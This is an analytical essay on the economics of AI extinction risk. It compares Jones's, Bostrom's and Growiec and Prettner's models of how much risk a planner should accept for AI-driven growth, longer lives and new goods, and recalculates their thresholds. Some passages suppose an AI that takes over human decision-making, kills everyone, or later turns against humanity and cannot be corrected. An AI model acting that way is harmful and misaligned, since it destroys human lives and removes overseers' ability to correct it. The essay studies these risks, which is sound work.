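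| γ | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 6 | v = 12 | Limit for very high v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 69% | 59% | 48% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 39% | 34% | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 35% | 32% | 29% | 27% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 28% | 27% | 26% | 25% |

When γ is 2, raising v from 2 to 12 lowers the threshold by about a fifth with the mortality gain, compared with more than three-quarters without it. The choice between a γ of 2 and 3 also matters much less with the gain, although logarithmic utility still gives far higher thresholds.

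Much the same happens when the risk continues for as long as AI exists. Jones points out that a person who faces both an annual hazard, h, and ordinary mortality, m, survives T years with probability e^(−(h+m)T), so only the sum of the two rates matters. If nobody can switch the AI off, cutting mortality by half a percentage point raises the highest acceptable hazard by the same amount. With γ at 2, the highest acceptable hazard rises from 0.25% to 0.75% a year when v is 2, and from 0.05% to 0.55% when v is 12. The first planner's limit is then about a third higher than the second's, instead of five times as high.

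### The discount rate and the number of people

The discount rate, R, now matters far more than v. If R were 4% instead of 2%, the threshold for a γ of 2 and 10% growth would fall from 29% to 18%, because the extra years come late and an impatient planner gives them little weight.

Jones's more patient planner, with ρ − b at −0.45%, was more cautious about a singularity when mortality stayed the same. But when mortality is halved, the extra patience makes the planner accept risks above 90%. The singularity threshold rises from 30.4% to 91.2% when γ is 2, from 26.9% to 91.0% when γ is 3, and from 95.1% to 99.2% when utility is close to logarithmic. The value of a year of life, v, has almost no effect here. With γ at 2, the threshold is 91.6% when v is 2 and 91.1% when v is 12.

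The thresholds are so high because R falls from 0.55% without AI to 0.05% with it. The future without AI counts as 182 years at full weight, and the future with AI as 2,000.

That second number depends heavily on population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate per person constant, so a lower death rate permanently raises population growth. If births and deaths are both 1% a year today, halving mortality makes a stable population grow by 0.5% a year. Half the value of the future with AI then lies more than about 1,400 years from now, by which time there would be around 1,000 times as many people as today.

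Jones recognises this concern and answers it with a different example. A fixed number of people, N, are born each year, each lives for exactly LE years, and the planner doesn't discount the future. Total welfare is

(1 − δ) · N · LE · u(c)

If AI doubles life expectancy, the population eventually doubles and then stops growing. The planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 50% for this, whatever the utility of a year of life, because that utility cancels out of the calculation. Jones concludes that permanent population growth is not important to the result. Permanent growth isn't needed for the risk threshold to be high, but it makes a large difference to how high the threshold is.

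The next table shows this with new calculations for a singularity that also halves mortality. Births and deaths both start at 1% a year, γ is 2 and v is 6. Time preference is 2% in the baseline and 0.55% in the patient case, which reproduces Jones's two discount rates.

| Whose lives the planner counts | Baseline | Patient planner |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with a constant birth rate per person | 30% | 91% |
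| Everyone, with a constant number of births per year | 23% | 34% |
| Only people alive today | 24% | 36% |

Most of the 91% comes from the extra births in a longer-lived population. If the number of births is fixed, it hardly matters whether the planner counts people not yet born, because AI lengthens their lives in the same proportion as everyone else's.

### Whether AI would reduce mortality this much

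Jones does not estimate how far mortality would fall. He mentions protein folding, drug discovery and the reading of medical images as early signs, and thinks an AI able to deliver 10% growth would surely reduce mortality as well. He uses a halving of mortality, which he calls a large change, as an illustration.

Even if mortality fell only from 1% to 0.9%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 111 years, the tolerable risk with 10% growth and a γ of 2 would be 9.7%, twice the figure without medical progress. But v would regain much of its influence, because the value of a year stops mattering only when most of the gain from AI consists of extra years. The tolerable risk would be 16% when v is 2 and 7.5% when v is 12.

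Medicine may also improve without AI. If it would lower mortality to 0.75% anyway, an AI that lowered it to 0.5% would justify a risk of 18% instead of 29%. Ordinary growth reduces the value of extra consumption in the same way.

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, doubts that AI systems just short of human-level general intelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines must go through long clinical trials and then take time to spread around the world. If Jones's fall in mortality came after 20 years instead of at once, the threshold would drop from 29% to 23%.

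### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom considers superintelligence, AI that could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He counts quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by how good they are, instead of using money or the value of a statistical life. He includes only people who already exist.

He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He objects to comparing it to Russian roulette because a player who refuses to pull the trigger is safe, while everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough, and about 170,000 people die every day.

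In his simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, people face the same risk of death every year as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country does today, around 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported this figure in November and noted that it remains theoretical. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

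(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%.

Bostrom also gives a general version, in which launching is worthwhile if

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are mortality before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year before and after. If quality stays the same, this is Jones's limit for a very high v, with no discounting and no births. The two papers' numbers differ so much because Bostrom assumes mortality falls by 97% instead of by half, and because his simplest model gives a year in the distant future the same weight as next year.

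Discounting future years of life at 3% a year, the rate Bostrom uses in most of his later models, lowers the threshold from 97% to 44%, because 1,400 years of life expectancy are then worth only 1.8 times as much as 40. A smaller medical advance also lowers the threshold. In Bostrom's example, superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because it cannot stop ageing, and the threshold is 33% without discounting.

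The tolerable risk also varies with age. At a 3% discount rate, the threshold is 76% for someone who expects to live 10 more years and 34% for someone who expects to live 60 more. Bostrom concludes that old and ill people should generally want an earlier launch than young and healthy people.

### Better years and diminishing returns to more of them

If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, the threshold in the 20-year case rises from 33% to 67%. In the 1,400-year case it rises only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because the years a person would live without the launch are already a small fraction of the years they could live after a successful one.

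Bostrom's calculation depends on the value of being alive through its quality multiplier. In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and v at 6, even infinite consumption makes a year only 7/6 as good as a year today. Consumption could make it twice as good only if v were 1, the lowest value that Rosen's argument allows. Someone who expects life to become twice as good must therefore believe that life today is barely better than death, that AI will raise the utility ceiling, or that better health will add something that consumption can't. In the 20-year case, a planner who sets the multiplier at Jones's ceiling would accept a 56% risk if v is 2 and a 38% risk if v is 12.

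Bostrom also allows for people who value extra years less when they already have many. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. Drawing on estimates from health economics, he makes the utility of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power of 0.74. In the simplest model without discounting, this lowers the 1,400-year threshold from 97% to 93% and the 20-year threshold from 33% to 26%.

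That exponent may be too high for choices like this one. It implies that people would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which seems high. For someone who would accept at most a 10% chance, the exponent is about 0.15. That person would accept a 42% risk for a life of 1,400 years, which is still large but far below 97%.

On a more extreme view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", living far beyond about 70 adds little to how well a life goes. Longer life would then justify much less risk, especially for the young, who could lose years they would otherwise probably have. Bostrom rejects this view because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, and superintelligence might prevent both. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.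 These patients valued their remaining time, although the study can't show how they would value another thousand years.

### When waiting makes AI safer

The thresholds so far are for a choice between launching AI now and never launching it. Most of Bostrom's paper concerns a planner who can wait while researchers make AI safer, and this planner is much more cautious about launching today.

Suppose that safety research cuts the risk of extinction by 10% a year. Each year of delay then saves some risk but costs the lives of those who die in the meantime. If nobody discounts the future and quality stays the same, launching at once is best only when the risk is below

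(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which the risk falls, about 0.105 here. This gives 19%, even though the reward is still a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Above that level, the planner should wait until the risk has fallen to 19%. The 97% threshold applies only if safety research achieves nothing.

With 3% discounting, the limit for an immediate launch is 15% if quality of life stays the same, 25% if life becomes twice as good, and 32% if it becomes ten times as good. The limit cannot exceed 34% however good life becomes, because a better future also gives the planner more reason to make sure of reaching it.

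Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a dangerous system is built, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. Effective anti-ageing treatments that did not depend on superintelligence would justify a longer pause, since fewer people would die during it. With 3% discounting and no option to wait, if life expectancy without superintelligence rose from 40 to 200 years, the simple threshold would fall from 44% to 12%.

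### Objections to counting only life years

Bostrom says in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a reply to critics, he adds that the simple model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%. It is not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and it leaves out fairness between people and the diminishing value of extra years.

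Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds such disclaimers unsatisfactory. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls one of them a "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom argue for rushing ahead and then, when challenged, retreat to the claim that he was only exploring one moral view. He also worries that policymakers will take the results literally. When another critic raised a similar concern, Bostrom agreed that people might misuse the paper in this way and said the same was true of much of his other work.

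The main dispute is about whose interests count. Häggström objects to leaving out future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom says that leaving them out is not his view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a better view and is worth studying separately. He adds that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

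Even a modest concern for later generations delays the recommended launch. With an initial risk of 50%, safety progress of 5% a year and no discounting, existing people maximise their life expectancy, at about 770 years, by launching after 9 years, when the risk is still 32%. If they gave up a tenth of those expected years, they could wait about 22 years and halve the risk to 16%.

Bostrom notes that the models treat a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain, much as Jones's planner does for smaller risks. One critic attacks the whole approach on this basis, arguing that hardly anyone would kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, even though that would leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom answers that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even when the expected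 number of deaths is the same, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. These are good reasons to reject the killing, but not to prefer a gamble that could leave no survivors.

Häggström also argues that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. He expects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would reject even 1%. If their reasons were purely selfish, this would mean they valued all the extra centuries at less than about 1% of the life they already expect, which is hard to reconcile with how much the hospital patients valued a few more months. Refusing makes more sense if people also care about their children, humanity as a whole, or who makes the decision. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because people who want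 to protect their grandchildren favour waiting and people with ageing parents favour speed.

Finally, Häggström wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom has told another critic that a patient can learn from an analysis of an operation and still make the final decision, and that an analysis of AI can likewise inform whoever ought to decide. But unlike a patient who declines surgery, people who reject superintelligence would still face the risk if someone else built it.

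## When the zero of utility is set at subsistence instead

According to Growiec and Prettner, a planner with a curvature of 2 should reject an AI if its risk of immediate extinction is above about 1 in 100,000. Jones's planner has the same curvature and would accept almost 5%. Growiec and Prettner's limit is lower even though they assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year instead of 10%, which should make the gamble more attractive. The gap arises mainly because they set utility at zero at a subsistence level of consumption and let the utility formula determine how much better life is than death, instead of using the VSL.

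### The model and its results

Yearly utility in their model is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

or log C when γ is 1. (They write the curvature as θ.) Someone with a consumption of 1 has a utility of zero, the same as someone who is dead. For γ above 1, this is Jones's function with an intercept of 1/(γ − 1), so the two functions have the same shape and differ only in how far they put present life above death.

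The planner compares a future in which people stay in charge with one in which AI takes over the important decisions. If people stay in charge, slow human decisions hold back the economy, and consumption grows at 1.75% a year. After a takeover, machines can do all the work, and the economy grows about as fast as computing power accumulates. Growiec and Prettner consider 20–30% a year plausible and test rates from 5% to 40%. But if the AI's goals conflict with human survival, it kills everyone at once. As in Jones's model, the tolerable risk is one minus the ratio of total utility if people stay in charge to total utility if AI takes over and people survive.

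With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, the April 2026 version of the paper gives a tolerable risk of 45% for a γ of 1, 0.28% for 1.5 and about 0.001% for 2. In one passage the authors write 0.0028% for the middle case, but their table and their discussion both give 0.28%. The smaller number is probably the fraction 0.0028 with a percent sign added by mistake. (The journal *Economic Modelling* published the paper in 2026, according to Growiec's publication list.)

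### The value of life that these results imply

To convert these results into a value of a year of life, v, we need to know how much people consume at the start. Growiec and Prettner call this only "today's consumption level" and give no number, but their results reveal it. With γ at 1, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the tolerable risk is

δ* = 313.9 / (33.3 × log C₀ + 333.3)

where C₀ is starting consumption. Their figure of 45.36% requires log C₀ to be 10.76, which makes C₀ 47,000. The same number reproduces their results for the other two curvatures. Readers can check it against the replication files that Growiec and Prettner posted in May 2026. It looks like a rich country's yearly consumption per person in dollars, in which case subsistence is one dollar a year.

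In this model,

v = (C₀^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ − 1)

or log C₀ when γ is 1. The next table applies this formula to a starting consumption of 47,000. The last column assumes that the unit is a dollar and spreads the VSL over 40 equal years.

| γ | Reported tolerable risk | Implied v | Implied VSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | $20 million |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | $810 million |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | $88 billion |

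Only the first row has a v within the working range of 2 to 12. Most people ignore a one-in-a-million chance of death, but someone with a VSL of $88 billion would pay $88,000, almost two years of consumption, to avoid it.

The implied v is so high because marginal utility rises steeply as consumption falls towards 1. When γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth 2.2 billion times as much to someone at subsistence as to someone who consumes $47,000. Almost all the value of being alive therefore comes from the first few dollars. A person living on $100 a year would have 99% of the utility that infinite consumption could provide. A person at today's level has 99.998%, so they have almost nothing to gain from AI but could still lose their life to it.

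Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) gives a more typical v because it rises much more slowly between subsistence and today's consumption. Multiplying C₀ by 1,000 adds only 6.9 to v when γ is 1, but multiplies v by about 1,000 when γ is 2.

### How the unit of consumption changes the answer

If subsistence is defined as one unit of consumption, the tolerable risk depends on which unit the economist uses. The next table shows new calculations for one person who consumes $47,000 a year, with the discount rate and growth rates unchanged.

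| Unit of consumption | C₀ | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cents per year | 4,700,000 | 37% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| Dollars per year | 47,000 | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Dollars per month | 3,917 | 52% | 1.0% | 0.014% |
| Thousands of dollars per year | 47 | 68% | 9.1% | 1.2% |

The person's life is the same in every row, but with γ at 2, an economist who calculates in thousands of dollars would accept 100,000 times as much risk as one who calculates in cents.

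Growiec and Prettner know that units could cause this problem, and they say in a footnote that C should be total consumption divided by the minimum a person needs to survive. This ratio is the same in dollars and cents, so it solves the problem if starting consumption is also a ratio. But a ratio of 47,000 would mean that people today consume 47,000 times what they need to survive, which would put subsistence at a dollar a year, too little for anyone to live on.

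A more believable minimum is $1,000 a year, one forty-seventh of present consumption, which is roughly what the world's poorest people live on. The last row of the table gives the tolerable risks for this minimum. The implied v is 3.9 when γ is 1, 12 when γ is 1.5 and 46 when γ is 2. The first two values are plausible, but 46 is almost four times the top of the working range, so the 1.2% threshold for a γ of 2 is still too low.

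### The same model with a plausible value of life

A planner can avoid choosing a subsistence level by setting v directly and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The next table shows the results for v at each end of the working range and at Jones's value of 6. These calculations are also new, and use a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% with AI and 1.75% without it.

| γ | Growiec and Prettner | v = 2 | v = 6 | v = 12 |
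|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 78% | 59% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 33% | 16% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 19% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

Setting v to 6 raises the tolerable risk 57-fold when γ is 1.5 and about 6,800-fold when γ is 2. With logarithmic utility, the tolerable risk rises only from 45% to 59%, because the implied v of 11 was already reasonable.

The 7.8% for a γ of 2 is higher than Jones's 4.9%. About half of the difference comes from faster growth with AI, and the rest from a higher discount rate and slightly slower ordinary growth.

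Growiec and Prettner's other results for a γ of 1.5 change just as much. In one scenario, a takeover brings rapid growth but extinction is certain at a known later date. AI is then worth developing only if that date is at least 196 years away, or 63 years with v at 6. In another, AI carries a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction and may also turn against humanity after 50 years because nobody can correct its goals. With v at 6, the highest acceptable chance of this later disaster rises from 1.2% to 68%. It can be this high because a disaster 50 years away counts for less than a quarter as much as one today at a 3% discount rate, and growth of 30% would bring people close to the utility ceiling long before then.

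They find that the planner never accepts an AI whose hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption. This can't be strictly true in their model, because the planner prefers AI when there is no hazard and so must also accept a small enough hazard. With their starting consumption, the planner would accept a hazard that starts at about 0.004% a year and doubles after 36 years. Their numerical search may have missed such a small value. If v is 6 and the hazard rises at the same pace, the planner would accept one that starts at about 0.3% a year.

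### The case for a subsistence zero

Growiec and Prettner set the utility of death at zero, so they can't allow negative utility for anyone alive. They therefore require consumption to be at least 1 and interpret this as the level below which a person dies.

Setting the zero of utility at subsistence has an advantage over Jones's approach, which implies that life is worse than death for many poor people when γ is 2. If the zero is the physical minimum for survival, everyone alive is above it. The planner also doesn't need an estimate of the value of a statistical life.

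But a single curve with high curvature can't fit both the lowest incomes and the American VSL. The next table gives the consumption at which utility must be zero for v to be 6, again using $47,000 as present consumption.

| γ | Zero point, as a share of present consumption | Zero point in dollars per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/403 | $117 |
| 1.5 | 1/16 | $2,900 |
| 2 | 1/7 | $6,700 |

With γ at 1.5 or 2, these zero points are well above what the poorest people live on. Lowering them to a true subsistence level raises v, and with γ at 2 it raises v far above any value that people's behaviour supports. The most likely explanation is that curvature isn't constant between subsistence and a rich country's consumption.

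The planner can leave that question open when making a decision about AI. The possible outcomes are death, present life and a richer life, and none of them involves living just above starvation. Below present consumption, the planner needs to know only the total difference in utility between death and present life. The subsistence method estimates this difference by extrapolating the curve downwards over a range where small changes in γ or in the minimum have enormous effects. The VSL measures it at people's actual level of consumption. Even a VSL that is off by a factor of three gives a better estimate than an extrapolation that can be off by a factor of thousands.

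Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a similar function without this problem. They also set utility at zero when consumption is 1, with a γ of 1.5, but they choose the level of consumption so that a year of life today is worth four years of consumption. They get this figure by taking an estimate of about 5 for the United States in 2019, raising it for growth since then and lowering it because their model also covers less wealthy countries. Present consumption is then about nine times the level at which utility is zero, instead of 47,000 times. With a v of 4 and Growiec and Prettner's other inputs, the tolerable risk would be 21%.

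*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which examines whether faster science is worth the added danger from new technologies, defines yearly utility as 2 plus the logarithm of income relative to today's income. Changing from dollars to cents multiplies both incomes by 100 and leaves their ratio unchanged, so v is 2 today in any currency. The author applies this value to everyone, rich or poor.

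Readers can check the threshold in any paper of this kind by calculating v, using just the utility function and starting consumption. If v is in the hundreds, the threshold is low more because of where the paper sets zero utility than because of any danger from AI. Readers can also change the unit of consumption throughout, including in the subsistence level, which should leave the threshold unchanged.

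### Which of their conclusions survive

Growiec and Prettner conclude that with realistic risk aversion, a planner would avoid developing transformative AI unless it was almost completely safe. This conclusion doesn't hold when the zero of utility is set at subsistence. With γ at 1.5 or 2, the tolerable risk is then at least 4% throughout the working range for v, and can be as high as 33%.

The tolerable risk depends heavily on risk aversion (γ), as they stress, but much less than they report. Raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers their tolerable risk by a factor of about 39,000, compared with 7.5 when v is held at 6. In their version, raising γ also raises the implied v from 11 to 47,000, so most of the apparent effect of risk aversion comes from the change in the value of life.

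Their advice against a takeover may still be right for people who think it would be very dangerous. They compare their thresholds with public estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, including the 10–25% that leaders of AI companies have mentioned. With γ at 1.5, that whole range is far above their threshold of 0.28%, but the recalculated threshold of 16% falls within it.

However, public estimates usually include the possibility that such an AI never arrives or never takes control, and the thresholds apply only if it takes control. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 50% chance of taking over. After a takeover, there is a 50% chance that its goals are wrong from the start and, if they aren't, a 50% chance that it later goes wrong and can't be corrected. The overall risk of doom is 19%, but the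 risk after a takeover is 75%. Another illustration matches a forecast of only 0.38% overall, yet the risk after a takeover is still 19%, almost half of it from later failures. These breakdowns are Growiec and Prettner's own guesses, not the forecasters' views. But they show that someone can give a low public estimate and still have good reason to refuse a takeover, even if they would tolerate a 16% risk.

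The conclusion that safety is worth a great deal is least affected by setting zero at subsistence. The calculation behind it uses logarithmic utility, for which the implied v was already reasonable. It estimates the share of consumption that people in a future with 30% growth would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the danger.

| Danger removed | Share reported | Share with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|
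| 10% risk of immediate extinction | 87% | 80% |
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% | 90% |
| 1% immediate risk, then 1% after 50 years | 25% | 20% |

Even with v at 2, people would give up 70% of their consumption to remove a 10% immediate risk. These shares are less of a sacrifice than they seem, because consumption grows so quickly. Someone who gives up 80% forever reaches each level of consumption about five years later than they otherwise would. If γ is 1.5 or 2 and v is 6, the share for a 10% risk is about 90%, which is close to the paper's claim that such people would give up almost everything.

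Growiec and Prettner infer from these shares that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That inference requires a further assumption about how much safety a given amount of money would buy, because they calculate only what complete safety would be worth. Jones's spending model includes both, and in it the best amount to spend is sometimes zero.

The paper lists several limits. Its model takes growth rates as given, so it can't find the best rate of growth or allow for growth that varies unpredictably. The discount rate is constant, although it might fall towards zero if medicine greatly lengthened lives. The utility function uses one number for both risk aversion and willingness to shift consumption over time. The list doesn't include starting consumption or the value of life. The paper tests many combinations of curvature, growth and discounting, but all of them use a starting consumption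 of 47,000, so the tests couldn't show how much the results depend on it.

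## What the value of a statistical life does not settle

The VSL determines how far the utility of present life is above that of death, but the low risk thresholds for extra consumption also depend on how far present life is below the utility ceiling. Jones extrapolates that distance from the curvature of the utility function. With v at 6 and γ at 2, the ceiling is only 1 above present life, and this distance can't be confirmed from the VSL.

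### How new goods can raise the ceiling

Jones and Trammell have since developed Trammell's objection to a fixed ceiling in *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026). They argue that consumption is a poor guide to living standards when the goods themselves change. One of their examples, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, is Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s. He died in 1836, at 58, of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today, but antibiotics were not available then.

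In their simplest model, yearly utility is the sum of the utilities from each good, and the utility from each good has a ceiling. More food, for example, adds less and less utility until it adds almost none. Each new good raises the limit on total utility, so utility can keep rising for as long as people keep inventing new goods.

Economists who study only the goods of their own time would miss how much new products can raise utility. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that utility levels off as people get more horses, and they would put the ceiling on utility far below what later products made possible.

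Growth statistics don't show the difference either. Trammell and Jones describe an economy that produces food, where productivity grows 5% a year. People later invent string quartets, for which productivity grows only 1% a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend a larger share of their money on quartets, and measured GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. If nobody had invented quartets, GDP would have kept growing at 5% and eventually been far higher, but people would be worse off.

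If an AI raises growth to 10% only by making existing goods cheaper, people approach the old ceiling and the thresholds calculated so far apply. But the same growth rate can bring a much larger gain if the AI invents goods as important as antibiotics were, because such goods raise the ceiling.

### Estimating utility growth from the VSL

We can't tell from data on saving and investment whether the ceiling has moved. Suppose that new products add a fixed amount to everyone's utility each year, whatever they spend. People are better off every year, but an extra dollar is worth the same to them as it would have been without those products, so they save and invest the same amount as they would have without them. Trammell points out in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that people weigh their total utility against the value of a dollar only in choices that involve a risk to life.

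The method starts from the definition of the VSL. If W is the utility of the rest of someone's life, measured relative to death, and M is the utility of one more dollar, then

VSL = W/M

and therefore W = VSL × M. Nobody can observe M, but interest rates show how fast it changes. Someone who saves a dollar at interest rate i gets 1 + i dollars next year and discounts next year's utility at the rate of time preference, ρ. People keep adjusting their saving until a dollar saved is worth as much to them as a dollar spent, which happens when M falls at a rate of i − ρ a year. The growth rate of lifetime utility is then

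growth of W = growth of VSL + ρ − i

This formula needs no estimate of curvature, no list of new products and no correction for inflation, as long as the VSL and the interest rate are both in current dollars.

Trammell and Jones set ρ at 1%. For the interest rate, they use the rate on short-term US government debt (Treasury bills) plus one percentage point. They add the point because Treasury bills are almost as convenient as cash, so investors accept a low return on them. For the VSL, they combine Costa and Kahn's estimates for 1940 to 1980 with the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million for 2024. The next table gives their results as average yearly rates, with small differences due to rounding.

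| Period | Growth of VSL | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Growth of 2.3% a year for 84 years makes lifetime utility about seven times as high. If the VSL instead rose in proportion to income, lifetime utility is about five times as high. Under the usual method, which applies a fixed utility function to growing consumption, lifetime utility only about doubles. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods explain the difference.

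### How fragile the estimate is

An error of one percentage point in any of the three inputs changes the total by a factor of about 2.3 over 84 years. In the version that ties the VSL to income, lifetime utility rises twelvefold if the right interest rate is the Treasury bill rate, fivefold if it is one point higher, and about twofold if it is two points higher. It hardly changes if the rate is three points higher, and falls by more than half if the rate is four points higher, which is three points above the baseline.

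Economists don't agree on the rate well enough to rule out such errors. The formula requires the return on a safe investment that ordinary people are willing to hold, and risky investments such as shares have historically paid much more than Treasury bills. Trammell and Jones say in their slides that allowing for risk can make utility growth negative, and that they are still working on this problem. Other changes raise the estimate. If people can't buy annuities (contracts that pay an income for life), mortality makes them discount the future more, and the rise since 1940 becomes 13-fold or 17-fold.

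The timing also looks odd. By this measure, lifetime utility almost tripled in the 1940s and has fallen by about a fifth since 1980, a period that brought personal computers, the internet and smartphones. The later fall may only reflect the change from Costa and Kahn's figures to a government figure that uses a different method. Trammell worried about this change of source in the earlier post and relied mainly on the figures for 1940 to 1980. With no time preference, lifetime utility rises by 61% over those years even if we assume a safe return of about 7% a year, far above what Treasury bills paid. A generous version of the usual method gives a 46% rise.

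A rapid rise in W could also have causes other than new goods. Since W measures life relative to death, it rises if people come to see death as worse, for example because they stop believing in heaven. Workers may also have become more afraid of dangers they used to underestimate. If people now value life more because it has better things in it, AI might add more of them. But if they have only become more averse to death, v is higher than it used to be and the planner has no new reason to expect a large gain from AI.

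The estimate is evidence that the ceiling can move, but it is too imprecise to show how far it has moved. We also can't infer from the past what AI would invent. A later rise in the VSL might show some of AI's benefits, but by then the planner would already have taken the risk.

### The gamble with a higher ceiling

In a static example with v at 6 and γ at 2, a planner who expects no ordinary growth would accept a 14% risk of extinction for a singularity. If AI also doubled the ceiling on utility from 7 to 14, the tolerable risk would rise to 1 − 6/14, or 57%.

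The next table repeats this for other values of v, and for an AI that raises the ceiling by only one unit.

| What happens to the ceiling | v = 2 | v = 6 | v = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| Rises by 1 | 50% | 25% | 14% |
| Doubles | 67% | 57% | 54% |

When the ceiling doubles, the tolerable risk of extinction stays at 50% or higher even if the value of life is very high, because doubling adds more utility when life is already worth more. Knowing how much AI could add to the value of life then matters much more to the planner than knowing what life is worth today.

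Lifetime utility in Trammell and Jones's main estimates rose about two and a half times as much as a fixed utility function would imply, so doubling may be less extravagant than it seems. On that reading, 84 years of ordinary invention more than doubled what the goods of 1940 could have provided. Ordinary invention might therefore also raise the ceiling again without AI.

In Jones's full model, with the doubled ceiling and a 2% discount rate, the future with AI is worth 14 × 50, or 700. If the ceiling stays at 7 without AI, that future is worth 325, so the tolerable risk is 54%. If ordinary invention would instead add the same 7 units to yearly utility 50 years later, the future without AI is worth 454, and the tolerable risk falls to 35%. If the delay is only 20 years, the tolerable risk is 20%. A planner should therefore ask how much sooner AI would bring these goods, as well as how good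 they would be.

The planner can't assume that utility will keep growing at its historical rate of 2.3% a year. Utility would then grow faster than a 2% discount rate shrinks it, so the future would have infinite value even without AI and the formula would stop working.

New goods also weaken the prediction behind Jones's stopping rule that v rises with consumption until growth is no longer worth the danger. Trammell notes that a new product could raise the value of an extra dollar by more than it raises total utility. The VSL would then fall, and people could become more willing to take risks as they got richer.

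### Losses beyond one's own life

The VSL also leaves out whatever people would lose in an extinction besides their own lives. Workers who take dangerous jobs expect the rest of humanity to carry on if they die. Some people want to stay alive partly for the sake of others, which raises their VSL, but wage data can't show what they would pay to prevent everyone's death.

Suppose that extinction would also destroy something worth F, which AI would not have improved. It might be the survival of human culture, or the completion of projects that take many generations. The future without AI is then worth L + F and a successful AI makes it worth L + F + G, so the tolerable risk becomes

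δ* = G/(L + F + G)

For an AI that delivers only consumption, F has the same effect as a higher value of life. At the baseline discount rate, an F of 50 years of consumption lowers the threshold as much as raising v by 1 does. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, setting F equal to L (325) lowers the threshold from 4.9% to 2.5%, as does raising v from 6 to 12.5.

F has a much larger effect than v when AI also lengthens lives or raises the ceiling. The next table shows this for γ = 2.

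| What AI delivers | v = 6, no F | v = 12.5, no F | v = 6, F = 325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 29% | 27% | 17% |
| Singularity with a doubled ceiling | 54% | 52% | 37% |

A higher v makes extra years and better years more valuable along with present life, so it raises the gain almost as much as the loss, while a higher F raises only the loss. For someone who expects AI to make lives much longer or better, it is therefore more useful to decide whether F is large than to refine the VSL.

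The common instinct that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths implies an F above zero. Jones says this instinct could justify more conservative thresholds. Under the formula, if extinction is twice as bad as that many separate deaths, F equals L and the threshold for 10% growth is 2.5%. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 0.5%. Wage studies cannot determine which multiple is right, and people may disagree about it far more than they disagree about v.

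In his paper on safety spending, Jones adds a term of this kind for future generations. He assumes that a newborn's life is worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, and that people care about a future population as large as the present one. This triples the value at stake and raises the best share of GDP to spend on safety from 15.8% to 29.5%. When he varies the other inputs at random, adding the term raises the average share from 8.1% to 18.4%.

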